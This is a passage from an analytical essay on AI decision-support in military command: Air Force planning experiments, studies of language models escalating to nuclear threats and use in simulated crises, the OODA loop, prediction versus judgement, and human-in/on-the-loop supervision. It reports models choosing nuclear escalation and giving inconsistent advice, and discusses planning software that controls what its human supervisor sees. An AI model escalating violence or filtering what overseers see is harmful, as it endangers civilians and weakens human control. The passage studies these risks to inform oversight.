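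Some of the wide gap between 97% and 48% comes from how hard the task was for the people. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the participants were overwhelmed and faced unfamiliar problems involving several services. A battle manager in DASH-2 had already told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The 48% is therefore a poor guide to how a full headquarters would perform, because staff there might be able to consult a naval officer and a cyber specialist.

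On the other hand, a real war may well produce unfamiliar problems faster than a crew can handle them. Ohlund has defended using such problems, arguing that a battle manager, like any staff officer, should prepare options from every service for a commander to choose from. If he is right, the software was useful where the crews were weak. The result still doesn't show that it would outperform specialists at their own work.

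The comparison also sets the best software against typical people. Henley calls the results initial and doesn't give the other six teams' scores or the number of plans behind each percentage. If the winning tool made 33 plans and 32 were good, for example, its true success rate could be as low as about 84%. Picking the winner after the event also favours a tool that got lucky. Even 84% would be far above 48%, so these doubts are more about how large the software's lead is than whether it has one.

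Data may matter more. According to Breaking Defense, the winning company had prepared the data for its tool. This is a legitimate part of building software, but it means the 97% measures the tool and the preparation together. A wartime headquarters receives data from many systems that don't fit together, and Cropsey named incompatible formats among his toughest problems. The experiment also used unclassified data so that companies and allies could take part, but much of the information that determines whether a real plan works, such as the range of an enemy radar, is secret.

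DASH-3 was also a poor test of the fault that Claude had described in DASH-2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added its effects by hand, as closed airfields or delays. A tool could do well in this test and still send a heat-seeking missile into cloud.

Generating the plan is only one of the 13 decisions in battle management, and it depends on earlier ones. If a boat has been misidentified, a plan to attack it is a bad plan, however well made. If a program made all 13 decisions, got each one right 97% of the time and made independent errors, it would get all 13 right only 67% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because people can catch an error before it reaches the next step, or lower, because some of the other decisions may be harder.

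The Air Force has since begun to test several decisions together. In May 2026, an experiment called MASH linked tools from different companies so that one identified what needed attention, another matched capabilities to it and a third generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. Ohlund said that early trends resembled previous successes but that analysis was still under way. He gave no figure for how often the whole chain produced a viable plan, which is the question the 67% calculation addresses.

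Another DASH round followed in July 2026. Teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and rapidly generate courses of action, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that the rules of engagement changed while the scenario was running. A plan that was valid when the software drafted it could therefore become invalid before anyone carried it out. Ohlund added that the problems were ambiguous and required trade-offs with no perfect answer. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that the Air Force announced the end of the round on 8 September. Neither account gives viability figures to compare with the 97% and 48%.

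### Language models in simulated crises

The DASH figures barely measure whether plans follow the commander's intent. Henley writes that a course of action should align with that intent, but the published score covers only whether plans were "viable and tactically valid". In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, warns against relying too heavily on quantitative measures for machine-made plans. Gallitelli pays particular attention to COA-GPT, whose developers scored its plans partly by counting casualties in a game. Casualties matter to almost any commander, but a low count doesn't show that the plan achieved what the commander wanted.

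Commanders also have wishes they rarely need to spell out, such as keeping a border skirmish from turning into a nuclear war. To test whether language models avoid such escalation, researchers have had them manage simulated crises.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented nations and found that most models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

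Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose at the same time, so neither could simply react to the other's choice.

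The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through protests and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each a number for his own analysis, but the models received only written descriptions. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one and notified only that player.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of four escalation levels. Any action at or above a level counts as reaching it, so a model that threatened a strategic strike also counts as having crossed the tactical threshold.

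| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These percentages come from few games. Each model played a leader 14 times, including both sides of the game against a copy of itself, so a single game changes a figure by seven points. GPT-5.2's 14% represents two games, and in both the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action into all-out war. Gemini's 7% represents one game, in which it chose all-out war itself.

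Eight of the 30 actions available to the models were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence but conceded nothing. Nuclear threats did little to help, because opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

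Deadlines sharply changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time and lost every game, but with one it crossed the threshold every time and won 75% of games. In one game, it acted with restraint for most of 18 turns, then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on the next turn, just before time ran out. It described the strikes as controlled and "strictly limited to military targets". A tired officer who skimmed that explanation might mistake the plan for a cautious one.

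Payne points out that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed. The result is still a problem for anyone testing a military planner, because most operations have a deadline of some kind. A headquarters that tested GPT-5.2 on problems without deadlines would have seen mostly restrained behaviour.

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked more models a simpler question. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model had to recommend one of five actions to a nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the state and the wording, ran every prompt five times on each of eight models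 with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers across the whole study.

On the escalation questions, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

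Five runs of the same escalation prompt all gave the same answer in only 43% of cases. In 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference could reflect each state's declared policy rather than bias. When the researchers reran a sample of prompts, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A good adviser should take such a policy into account, so its advice to a state that threatens early nuclear use might have to differ from its advice to China.

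Adding sentences to the prompt had a smaller effect. When the prompt said that the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The share did not change significantly for the other five models.

### Whether simulated play predicts advice

Payne's models played heads of state in a game, which is a different task from helping a staff. They commanded their countries and had an opponent to beat, and every game had a winner. The instructions pushed some of them towards risk. In one scenario, a model playing a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and one of the leaders had a reputation for taking risks. A model that escalated in that role may have been following the intent it was given. A staff could give the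 same model a different purpose, such as ending the crisis without a nuclear exchange, and might get very different plans.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both 2026 studies, and its results depended heavily on the set-up. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 64% of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the difference is that each game gave it many chances to cross the threshold. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and even a 2% chance on every turn would add up to about 28% over a game. Most of the rest probably comes from the deadlines and from playing against an opponent who also escalated.

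Jensen and colleagues' questions are closer to a request for advice, but they also leave out much of what a staff does. A model could not ask for more information, consult allies or make an offer conditional on the other side's response. The researchers write that their test does not approximate real use. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time. Across all four subjects, the models' own proposals often combined listed options or attached conditions to them.

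A system in a real headquarters would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, and staff who could challenge its advice. Any of these could make that advice more or less cautious. The 2026 studies also lack a human comparison. Experts might disagree with one another about as often as each model's own answers differed, but Jensen and colleagues had no expert answers to test this.

These objections are good reasons not to read Payne's 64% or 86% as a forecast of what a model would recommend in a war. They are weaker objections to the finding that answers vary. If a model recommends a nuclear threat on one run and negotiations on the next, given the same facts and purpose, at least one of the answers probably serves that purpose badly. A staff that asks only once would not know that the model could give a different answer.

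A headquarters can test for this without settling whether wargames predict wars. It can give its own system the same problem several times, shuffling the options and adding or removing a deadline. If the recommendation changes when the orders and the facts have not, the staff should work through that question itself. The lifeboat case would need a different test, because a planner with the wrong goal could stay beside the empty ship on every run.

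## Observation, prediction and judgement in the decision cycle

The planner that stayed beside the empty ship had accurate data, and it may have forecast the movements of nearby boats very well. It failed because nobody changed its goal when the crew left, and a faster computer or a better camera would not have fixed that. Dividing a military decision into parts helps show which of them software can take over. Armed forces usually do this with a cycle that an American fighter pilot devised, and two scholars have since proposed a division that comes from economics.

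### Boyd's cycle

John Boyd (1927–1997) flew for the US Air Force, shaped its fighter tactics and later gave long briefings on war in general. He held that everyone in a contest repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts, a cycle soldiers call the OODA loop. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was talking about operating inside an opponent's loop by the mid-1970s but did not define it in writing. As late as 1989 he described it as four steps in a row. He sketched the diagram of the loop only in the early 1990s, for his last briefing.

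In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd diagrammed the decision cycle as observation, orientation, decision and action. Observation takes in outside information and unfolding circumstances. Orientation, the most detailed part of the diagram, combines a person's cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences and new information through analysis and synthesis. Boyd called the decision a hypothesis and the action a test, because whoever acts is guessing how the world will respond. The result feeds back into observation. Arrows also run directly from orientation to observation and to action, because people's understanding of a situation often guides what they look at or do without their stopping to decide.

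Suppose three fast boats head towards the drifting ship at dusk. The officer ashore once served on fisheries patrol and knows that local crews race home at that hour, so she takes them for fishermen. A colleague from another coast might see the start of an attack. Both have the same radar picture but orient differently. Her orientation also guides what she looks for next. She has a drone film the decks to test her hypothesis, which wet nets would support.

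*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) quotes Boyd as writing that orientation "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". Present cycles in turn shape future orientation. For example, an officer who has wrongly suspected fishermen three nights in a row will see the boats differently on the fourth night, and may judge them better or worse as a result.

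### Whether the faster side wins

Boyd advised fighting at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, getting inside the adversary's decision cycle, so that the adversary's picture of events no longer matches what is happening. INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, notes that people often reduce his work to the claim that the shorter loop always wins. HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, quotes the broader conclusion of his final briefing, that people need decision loops, and the ability to get inside other people's, to comprehend and adapt to an unpredictable reality.

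The simpler version is popular with advocates of military AI. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, writes, "Human loops are vulnerable; digital loops are fast and flexible." War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes a more radical model for operations so fast that deliberate decisions become the bottleneck. In this model, the software calculates a single best outcome, attaches a confidence score and triggers the action, so the cycle consists only of predicting and acting.

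The faster side wins only if software shortens the whole decision cycle and finishing first leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. The extra speed must also not worsen anyone's understanding.

The Air Force's experiments showed that software shortens planning, but planning may take up little of the decision cycle. Drone A needs nine minutes to reach the radar contact. If a program assigns it in one second, rather than a person in two minutes, the officer gets her first picture after about nine minutes instead of eleven. Against a missile that arrives in three minutes, two minutes of deliberation would use up most of the time available, so the bottleneck War Room describes is real in that case.

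Completing the decision cycle first matters most where each move quickly changes the opponent's position, as in a dogfight. Critics whom Johnson cites see little use for the loop in nuclear brinkmanship, civil wars or insurgencies. The loop may not help much off the coast either, because raiders can wait behind a headland until the drones run low on fuel, and a planner gains nothing by completing a thousand cycles in the meantime.

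The weakest assumption is that deciding faster does not reduce understanding. *Speed versus Quickness* describes a contest in which side B has faster decision loops, but side A can follow how B is orienting itself and B cannot follow A. Side A then controls the pace and holds the initiative. The raiders could be in side A's position if they notice that a drone inspects every boat that comes within two kilometres of the ship. They can then send a hired fishing boat from the north, wait for the drone to turn, and come in from the south. A planner that reassigns drones in a second will send a drone to the decoy every time, and will do so sooner than a tired officer would.

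Acting quickly on a mistaken assessment can also be catastrophic. In 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for an incoming missile. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false. If a predict-act system had given the alarm a high confidence score, nobody would have been in a position to make that judgement.

Speed can also make software less reliable. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) discusses eight conditions that favour machine learning, one of which is that what the software learned about should not change quickly. If AI speeds up war, it undermines this condition. Lindsay also revives an argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field, sometimes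 by programmers flown out to ships by helicopter. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Programs can now rewrite code in minutes, which weakens his argument, but somebody still has to notice the fault first.

Boyd wrote that the cycle takes longer at higher levels of an organisation, and that the faster rhythm below has to work within the slower one above for the organisation to stay coherent. The drone planner can change assignments every minute as long as the officer's purpose changes more slowly. If the planner also revised the purpose every minute, the tug's captain and the ship's crew could not rely on anything the officer had told them.

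A faster cycle is therefore a large advantage when both sides understand the situation equally well, and it may be indispensable for tasks such as missile defence. If their understanding is unequal, the faster side may or may not have the advantage.

### Data, prediction, judgement and action

Boyd's diagram does not show what a machine could take over, because its orientation step mixes facts, habits and values. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) separates these by dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Avi Goldfarb is an economist who studies AI, and Jon Lindsay revived Parnas's argument, as discussed above.

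Prediction here means using available information to fill in missing information. Examples include forecasting tomorrow's weather, identifying whether a shape in a photograph is a boat, and working out what a foreign sentence means. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. In Lindsay's example, a forecasting program can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet and how much they dislike carrying it.

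The four parts roughly match Boyd's four steps, with data as observation and prediction as orientation. In a note from the article, reprinted by the trade site OODA Loop, Goldfarb and Lindsay match judgement to "decide". The fit is loose because Boyd's orientation includes traditions and experience, which contain much of what people care about. A headquarters that treats orientation as only prediction and hands it to a program may be handing over more than it intends.

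Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best where data are plentiful and judgement is clear. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, the summary of an earlier paper by the pair, adds that such cases are rare in war, where problems are usually ambiguous and reliable data scarce. Crossing the two conditions gives four kinds of task, each of which comes up off the coast:

| | Judgement is clear | Judgement is difficult |
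|---|---|---|
| **Data are plentiful** | Scheduling flights so that every drone returns with fuel | Choosing between the ship and the lifeboat when cameras show both clearly |
| **Data are sparse** | Picking out raiders among fishing boats, when few raiders have ever been filmed | Firing on a boat when nobody knows what its crew intends |

The planner can do the fuel schedule alone. It can track the ship and the lifeboat and work out what would be lost with each choice, but the officer has to choose between them. A person also has to decide whether to fire on a boat of unknown intent, despite having no more data than the machine, and may also get it wrong. The framework identifies tasks that machines do badly, but it doesn't establish that people do them well.

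Identifying raiders is the task people are most tempted to automate too early, because everyone agrees that the drones should watch raiders and leave fishermen alone, which makes the rule easy to write. But a program with few examples of raiders will still label every boat, and its labels may look as certain as the fuel figures.

Tasks also move between cells. If raiders start using stolen fishing boats, last month's video becomes a poor guide. The Brookings summary warns that once AI gets good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem. Since 2022, tasks have also moved quickly in the other direction. Older programs needed thousands of examples of the task at hand, but language models can draft a plan for an unfamiliar mission from the documents alone, as COA-GPT did. Their general knowledge may partly make up for sparse data about a task, though it won't reveal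 where the raiders are tonight.

### Two plans with the same facts

Two fast boats ignore every warning and keep coming towards the ship. The planner proposes two ways to turn them back. Plan A has the armed drone fire across their path once the officer gives the order. It succeeds 90% of the time but has a 5% chance of hitting a civilian boat nearby. Plan B uses only loudspeakers and low passes. It succeeds 75% of the time and puts no civilian boat at risk.

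To compare them, multiply the probability of each outcome by its worth and add up the results. Let success be worth 100 and failure nothing. If hitting a civilian boat costs *H*, the plans are worth:

- Plan A: 0.90 × 100 − 0.05 × *H*
- Plan B: 0.75 × 100 = 75

Plan A scores 80 and wins if the harm is assigned a severity of 200, but scores 70 and loses to plan B if the severity is 400. The choice changes at 300. Two officers could accept every probability on the screen and still choose different plans because they disagree about how bad the harm would be, and no amount of radar data will show whether the right severity is above or below 300.

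A planner that ranks plans only by their chance of success always picks plan A, just as it would if *H* were zero, so leaving *H* out amounts to judging that it is zero.

The weight given to the harm also determines how precise the prediction needs to be. When the harm is weighted at 200, plan A is better as long as the risk to civilians is below 7.5%, and at 400 the limit falls to 3.75%. If the planner's 5% could be anything between 3% and 8%, neither officer can be sure which plan her own values favour, and neither can see this from a display that shows only "5%".

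The officer's written intent doesn't give a value for *H*. She said she could accept losing a drone but not harming a fisherman. Taken literally, this makes *H* infinite and rules out any plan with any risk of harming one, including plan B, because a drone could fall onto a boat. She probably means that the risk must stay below some limit, such as one in a thousand. Her staff can give the planner a value for *H* or a risk limit, but someone has to choose it, and the law restricts the choice.

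### Whether cheaper prediction makes judgement more important

Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude from their framework that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war. They compare prediction to bread and judgement to butter. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and so want more butter. Similarly, as AI makes prediction easier, militaries will use more of it and need more judgement, which only people supply.

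AI almost certainly makes prediction easier, but the predictions are not always good. Good prediction also needs data, which are scarce in war. Goldfarb and Lindsay, quoted by OODA Loop, call the overall effect on decisions indeterminate. Organisations will make more predictions, but their performance won't always improve.

The link between prediction and judgement comes from a mathematical model in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019). In the model, a decision-maker has a safe option with a known value and a risky one whose value depends on the situation. Unlike in most economic models, the decision-maker does not know what the risky option is worth in each situation and has to spend effort working it out. The paper calls this effort judgement.

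With invented numbers, the model works as follows. A boat capsizes two miles from the ship, and the people in the water are equally likely to be fishermen or raiders. The officer can keep all her drones on guard, which is worth 40 to her in either case. Or she can send one to circle over the wreck and guide rescuers, leaving a gap in the guard. All things considered, that will be worth either 100 or −100, and until she thinks it through, both seem equally likely for each group. The average results are:

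| | She cannot tell who they are | A drone identifies them |
|---|---:|---:|
| **She has not thought it through** | 40 | 40 |
| **She has thought through both cases** | 55 | 70 |

Without judgement, sending the drone is worth zero on average, so she keeps it on guard, and learning who is in the water does not change her decision. With judgement but no identification, she sends the drone only if that is right for both groups, which happens a quarter of the time. The average value is then 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 40 = 55. With both judgement and identification, she sends it whenever that is right for the people actually there, which is half the time, and the average rises to 70.

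Identification therefore doubles what her judgement adds, from 15 to 30, which supports the comparison with butter. But if the effort of thinking it through outweighs that 30, perhaps because the ship is under attack, she won't do it, and then the identification is worthless too. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement are complements only if judgement isn't too difficult.

The example also complicates the larger conclusion. If the drone identifies the people first, she has to think through only one case instead of two, so she makes fewer judgements, even though each one is worth more.

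The two plans against the fast boats show the opposite effect. Suppose the planner could forecast perfectly whether plan A's shots would hit a civilian boat, while plan A's chance of success stayed at 90%. Both officers would then choose plan A when the shots would miss the boat and plan B when they would hit it. Better prediction would make their disagreement over whether the harm should count as 200 or 400 irrelevant, because any figure above 15 leads to the same choices. Agrawal and colleagues give a similar example of a bank that refuses a card payment when it knows the payment is fraudulent. The bank needs to weigh the cost of refusing an honest customer against the cost of paying a thief only when it is unsure.

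As prediction becomes easier, some judgements become more valuable and others unnecessary. Prediction can settle which risk to run when people agree on what they want to avoid, but not whether the crew's safety justifies leaving strangers in the water.

People won't necessarily spend more time on a judgement because it matters more to the outcome. A headquarters could use easily produced predictions to generate three hundred plans and have the same officer approve them all. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that how better prediction affects judgement depends greatly on whether it allows decisions to be automated.

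Much of the argument depends on the claim that only people supply judgement, and Agrawal and colleagues present this claim as an assumption of their model. It can be challenged because judgement may already be mixed into the predictions, people can write it down in advance, and machines may now be able to do some of it.

### Judgement inside the machine

Johnson objects that, in practice, prediction by machines will not stay separate from judgement by people. Under stress, people offload thinking onto software, and rivalry between states pushes armed forces to automate before others do. The values built into the software then become hard to distinguish from its findings. One of Johnson's examples is a digital assistant that NATO and Johns Hopkins University were developing to decide which wounded people should get care first. Estimating a casualty's chance of survival is prediction, but the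 order of treatment also depends on a judgement about whether an injured civilian counts as much as a soldier, and a ranked list does not show who made that judgement.

When the planner marks a boat "suspected raider" in red, the label also combines a prediction with a judgement. The prediction is the probability that the boat is a raider, and the judgement is the threshold for raising the alarm, which depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a raider is nine times as bad as bothering a fisherman, the program should raise the alarm at a probability of 10%, whereas it should wait for 50% if the two errors are equally bad. An officer who sees only the red mark can't tell which threshold the programmers chose, and may mistake a one-in-ten chance for a near certainty.

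The example supports Johnson's point about practice, but it also shows that prediction and judgement can be separated. The display could give the probability and let her headquarters set the threshold. This takes effort and screen space, and whoever buys the software has to ask for it.

The threshold is also a judgement that people can make in advance. Lindsay accepts that a machine may decide by itself when people can specify the decision beforehand as "if X, then Y" and have plenty of data for telling whether X is true. Rules of engagement already work partly like this, and so does the order that the armed drone must not fire by itself. A judgement made calmly in port may well be better than one a tired officer makes in seconds at night.

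Johnson replies that specifying every contingency would take too long. The bigger danger is that a fixed measure stays in use when it no longer serves its purpose. Gallitelli cites the "body count" of enemy dead that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, relied on in Vietnam, though it was a poor guide to whether the United States was winning. The goal of inspecting every boat near the drifting ship likewise stopped serving its purpose when the crew left.

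A headquarters can reduce this danger by writing down what a fixed judgement depends on. The goal of guarding the ship could include the condition that the crew is aboard, and the planner could alert the officer if that stops being true. This would have saved the lifeboat. The method works only for assumptions somebody thought to write down, and in this case it also requires a drone or a radio message to report that the crew has left.

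Language models raise a harder problem for the framework. Agrawal and colleagues wrote in 2019 that, outside simple closed environments, an AI had no way to work out what people value. Current models can read the officer's intent, compare plans A and B, and recommend plan B because she said she could not accept harming a fisherman. They might also suggest following the lifeboat, although no rule mentions one, because the intent was to keep the crew alive. Lindsay's list of unfavourable conditions includes tasks that need long chains of reasoning and background knowledge, but these are a much smaller obstacle than they were in 2023.

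One way to keep the framework is to call this prediction too. Developers train language models on human writing and on people's ratings of answers, so a model that recommends plan B may be predicting what a person with the officer's stated values would choose. But if a program can predict judgements accurately, it can supply much of what the framework reserves for people. In remarks from their research quoted by OODA Loop, Goldfarb and Lindsay left open when people will automate judgement and whether some components of it cannot be automated.

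A staff can measure how closely a model's values match its commander's by presenting the two plans repeatedly, raising plan A's risk to civilians a little each time, and noting when the recommendation changes. If the model switches to plan B at a risk of 6%, its implied value for the harm is 15 ÷ 0.06 = 250. If the officer would switch at 3%, her figure is 500, and the model will recommend plan A at some risks to fishermen that she would reject. The test takes little effort and also shows whether the model has a stable figure, which the results of Jensen and colleagues give some reason to doubt.

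Even if a model's estimate matched the officer's figure exactly, it would have no authority until she adopted it. Her figure counts because her superiors gave her the command and can hold her to account for it. The argument for keeping people in these decisions now rests less on what machines can't do than on who is entitled to decide what a fisherman's safety is worth.

### What the supervisor does not see

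In practice, the officer may not see the same situation as the planner. The planner sends the drones, so it chooses where their cameras point, and it may also choose which video and which plans she sees. *Interactive OODA Processes* proposes a separate cycle for the machine, which designers can then combine with the human one. When the two are combined, the officer's cycle starts largely from the machine's output.

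In Boyd's diagram, an arrow runs from orientation back to observation because what people already understand affects what they look for. The officer looked for nets because she knew the local fishermen. If a program misunderstands the situation, the error will affect where it points the drones' cameras next, and they may never film the evidence that would correct it.

Suppose ten raiding boats approach from the north over several weeks and ten from the south. The planner starts out expecting nine in ten to come from the south, so it spends 90% of its search time there. If the drones spot boats in proportion to the time they spend looking, they find nine in the south and one in the north. This tally appears to confirm the planner's expectation exactly. An officer who sees only the tally will agree with the planner, and she can't correct the error from the tally alone. If the screen also shows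 the hours of searching in each area, she can work out that the drones found the same number of boats per hour in both.

Johnson cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that a system has power over people's "cognitive intake" when it chooses what to present without disclosing what it left out. A short, clean display is one of the main attractions of such software for a busy headquarters, but the supervisor cannot question what it leaves out. The lifeboat is an extreme case. If no camera follows it, the supervisor receives no information about it, and the map of the ship and its three drones still looks complete.

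The commander also loses an independent check on the plan. If a staff officer says that plan A carries a 5% risk, she can ask the intelligence officer, who may have other sources. But if the same planning software chose the search area, counted the boats and estimated the risk, she will see any error repeated when she checks its display again. She is also unlikely to go through the underlying data when time is short. Just Security, a website on law and security policy, points out that decision-makers in a crisis have neither the time nor the inclination to check how a model was trained.

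*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) proposes measures for judging military AI by whether it makes the battlefield easier to understand, supports sound reasoning under uncertainty and improves decisions through feedback. In the coastal mission, a planner that met these standards would show the areas it had not searched, the range around each risk estimate and the best plan it had rejected. With the rejected plan B on the screen beside plan A, the officer could see what her choice depended on.

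None of this helps her find things that neither she nor the software has thought to look for. For that, she needs some flying time that the planner doesn't control, so that she can point a camera at a stretch of water just because she feels uneasy about it. The staff's plan to keep two drones far out at all times would have left her no such time, while the plan to keep one close to the ship would have left six hours.

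## What "human on the loop" means

The officer ashore can point a camera where she likes, but that helps her only if she can then change what the drones do. In military terms, she is "on the loop" for the flying, which goes ahead unless she overrules it, and "in the loop" for the shooting, which needs her order.

### From engineering to the armed forces

The "loop" in these phrases originally meant a feedback loop. In a heating system, a sensor measures the temperature, a controller compares it with the set temperature and adjusts the heater, and the sensor then measures the result. A person who reads a gauge and turns a valve by hand is part of the same kind of loop.

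In what engineers call supervisory control, a computer handles direct control, such as reading a gauge and turning a valve, while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when necessary. Writing for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning, programming the automation, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience.

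The officer does all of these. She decides what the guard mission must achieve, and her staff enters the goals and limits. She watches the drones, works out why drone B reports an empty sea, sends another drone to look, and has the settings changed before the next mission. Much of her influence comes from planning and programming before any drone takes off, although the term "on the loop" suggests only watching and stepping in.

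The U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) equated supervisory control of drones with having a "man on the loop". Under the plan, people would monitor how aircraft carried out certain decisions instead of making each decision themselves. They could still override an aircraft, or change how much freedom it had, at any point in a mission.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by how much humans are involved. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and use force only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it can do both without any human input.

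*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces three other meanings of "in the loop": in aviation, the person's role is to prevent harm; in the debate about autonomous weapons, it is to authorise serious actions; and in machine learning, it is to provide corrections that are used as training data. An officer who rejects an assignment could be doing all three at once without knowing that the rejection is used as training data.

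### What happens if nobody answers

The same terms apply to planning software. A human in the loop must approve each specified action before the machine takes it. A human on the loop watches the machine proceed by itself and can stop or change what it does. When humans are out of the loop, the machine acts and no one can intervene in time.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Nothing passes the gate until someone opens it, whereas a machine with a switch keeps running until someone presses it. You can tell the two apart by asking what happens if the officer does nothing. The armed drone doesn't fire, but all three drones keep flying wherever the planner sends them.

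Aviation researchers call the first arrangement management by consent, because the system acts only after a person agrees. They call the second management by exception, because the system acts unless a person objects.

The labels apply to individual decisions, not to whole machines or people. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, which the car asks the driver to confirm, and on the loop for the route, which the car picks unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for the driver to intervene, so the driver has no influence on that decision at that moment, though they may have set the brakes' sensitivity beforehand.

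Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide automation more finely. They use a ten-level scale, which Sheridan and William Verplank had proposed in 1978 for undersea robots. Applied to a new task for a drone, it looks like this:

| Level | What the computer does | If the officer does nothing |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The drone stays on its old task |
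| 2 | Lists all the options | The drone stays on its old task |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The drone stays on its old task |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The drone stays on its old task |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if she approves | The drone stays on its old task |
| 6 | Gives her a limited time to veto, then acts | The drone goes |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs her | The drone goes |
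| 8 | Acts, and informs her if she asks | The drone goes |
| 9 | Acts, and informs her if it decides to | The drone goes |
| 10 | Acts and ignores her | The drone goes |

Baum and Laux point out that moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the person's role from approving actions to stopping them. Level 5 is management by consent, and level 6 is management by exception. At level 7, the officer is still on the loop if she can recall the drone after it has left. At levels 8 and 9, she may have a working recall button but not know that she should press it. At level 10, she is out of the loop.

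Parasuraman and colleagues apply the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The drone planner might operate at level 8 when pointing cameras, level 7 when assigning tasks and level 5 when firing. A headquarters that describes the whole system as "level 7" omits the different levels for firing, the decision people care about most, and for pointing cameras, which determines what the officer sees.

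It also matters who starts the intervention. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025), which deals with business software, describes a supervisor on the loop as someone who steps in on her own judgement rather than when the system prompts her. The planner's alerts are useful, but they cover only the problems it can detect, so an officer who waits for them leaves the rest unsupervised.

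### The Pentagon's three kinds of weapon

The US Department of Defense sorts weapons by what the operator does about selecting and attacking targets, not by how advanced the technology is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches its categories to the loop terms:

| Loop term | Pentagon category | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets |
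| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches the weapon attack and can halt it |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous | Switches the weapon on, after which it selects and attacks targets without further intervention |

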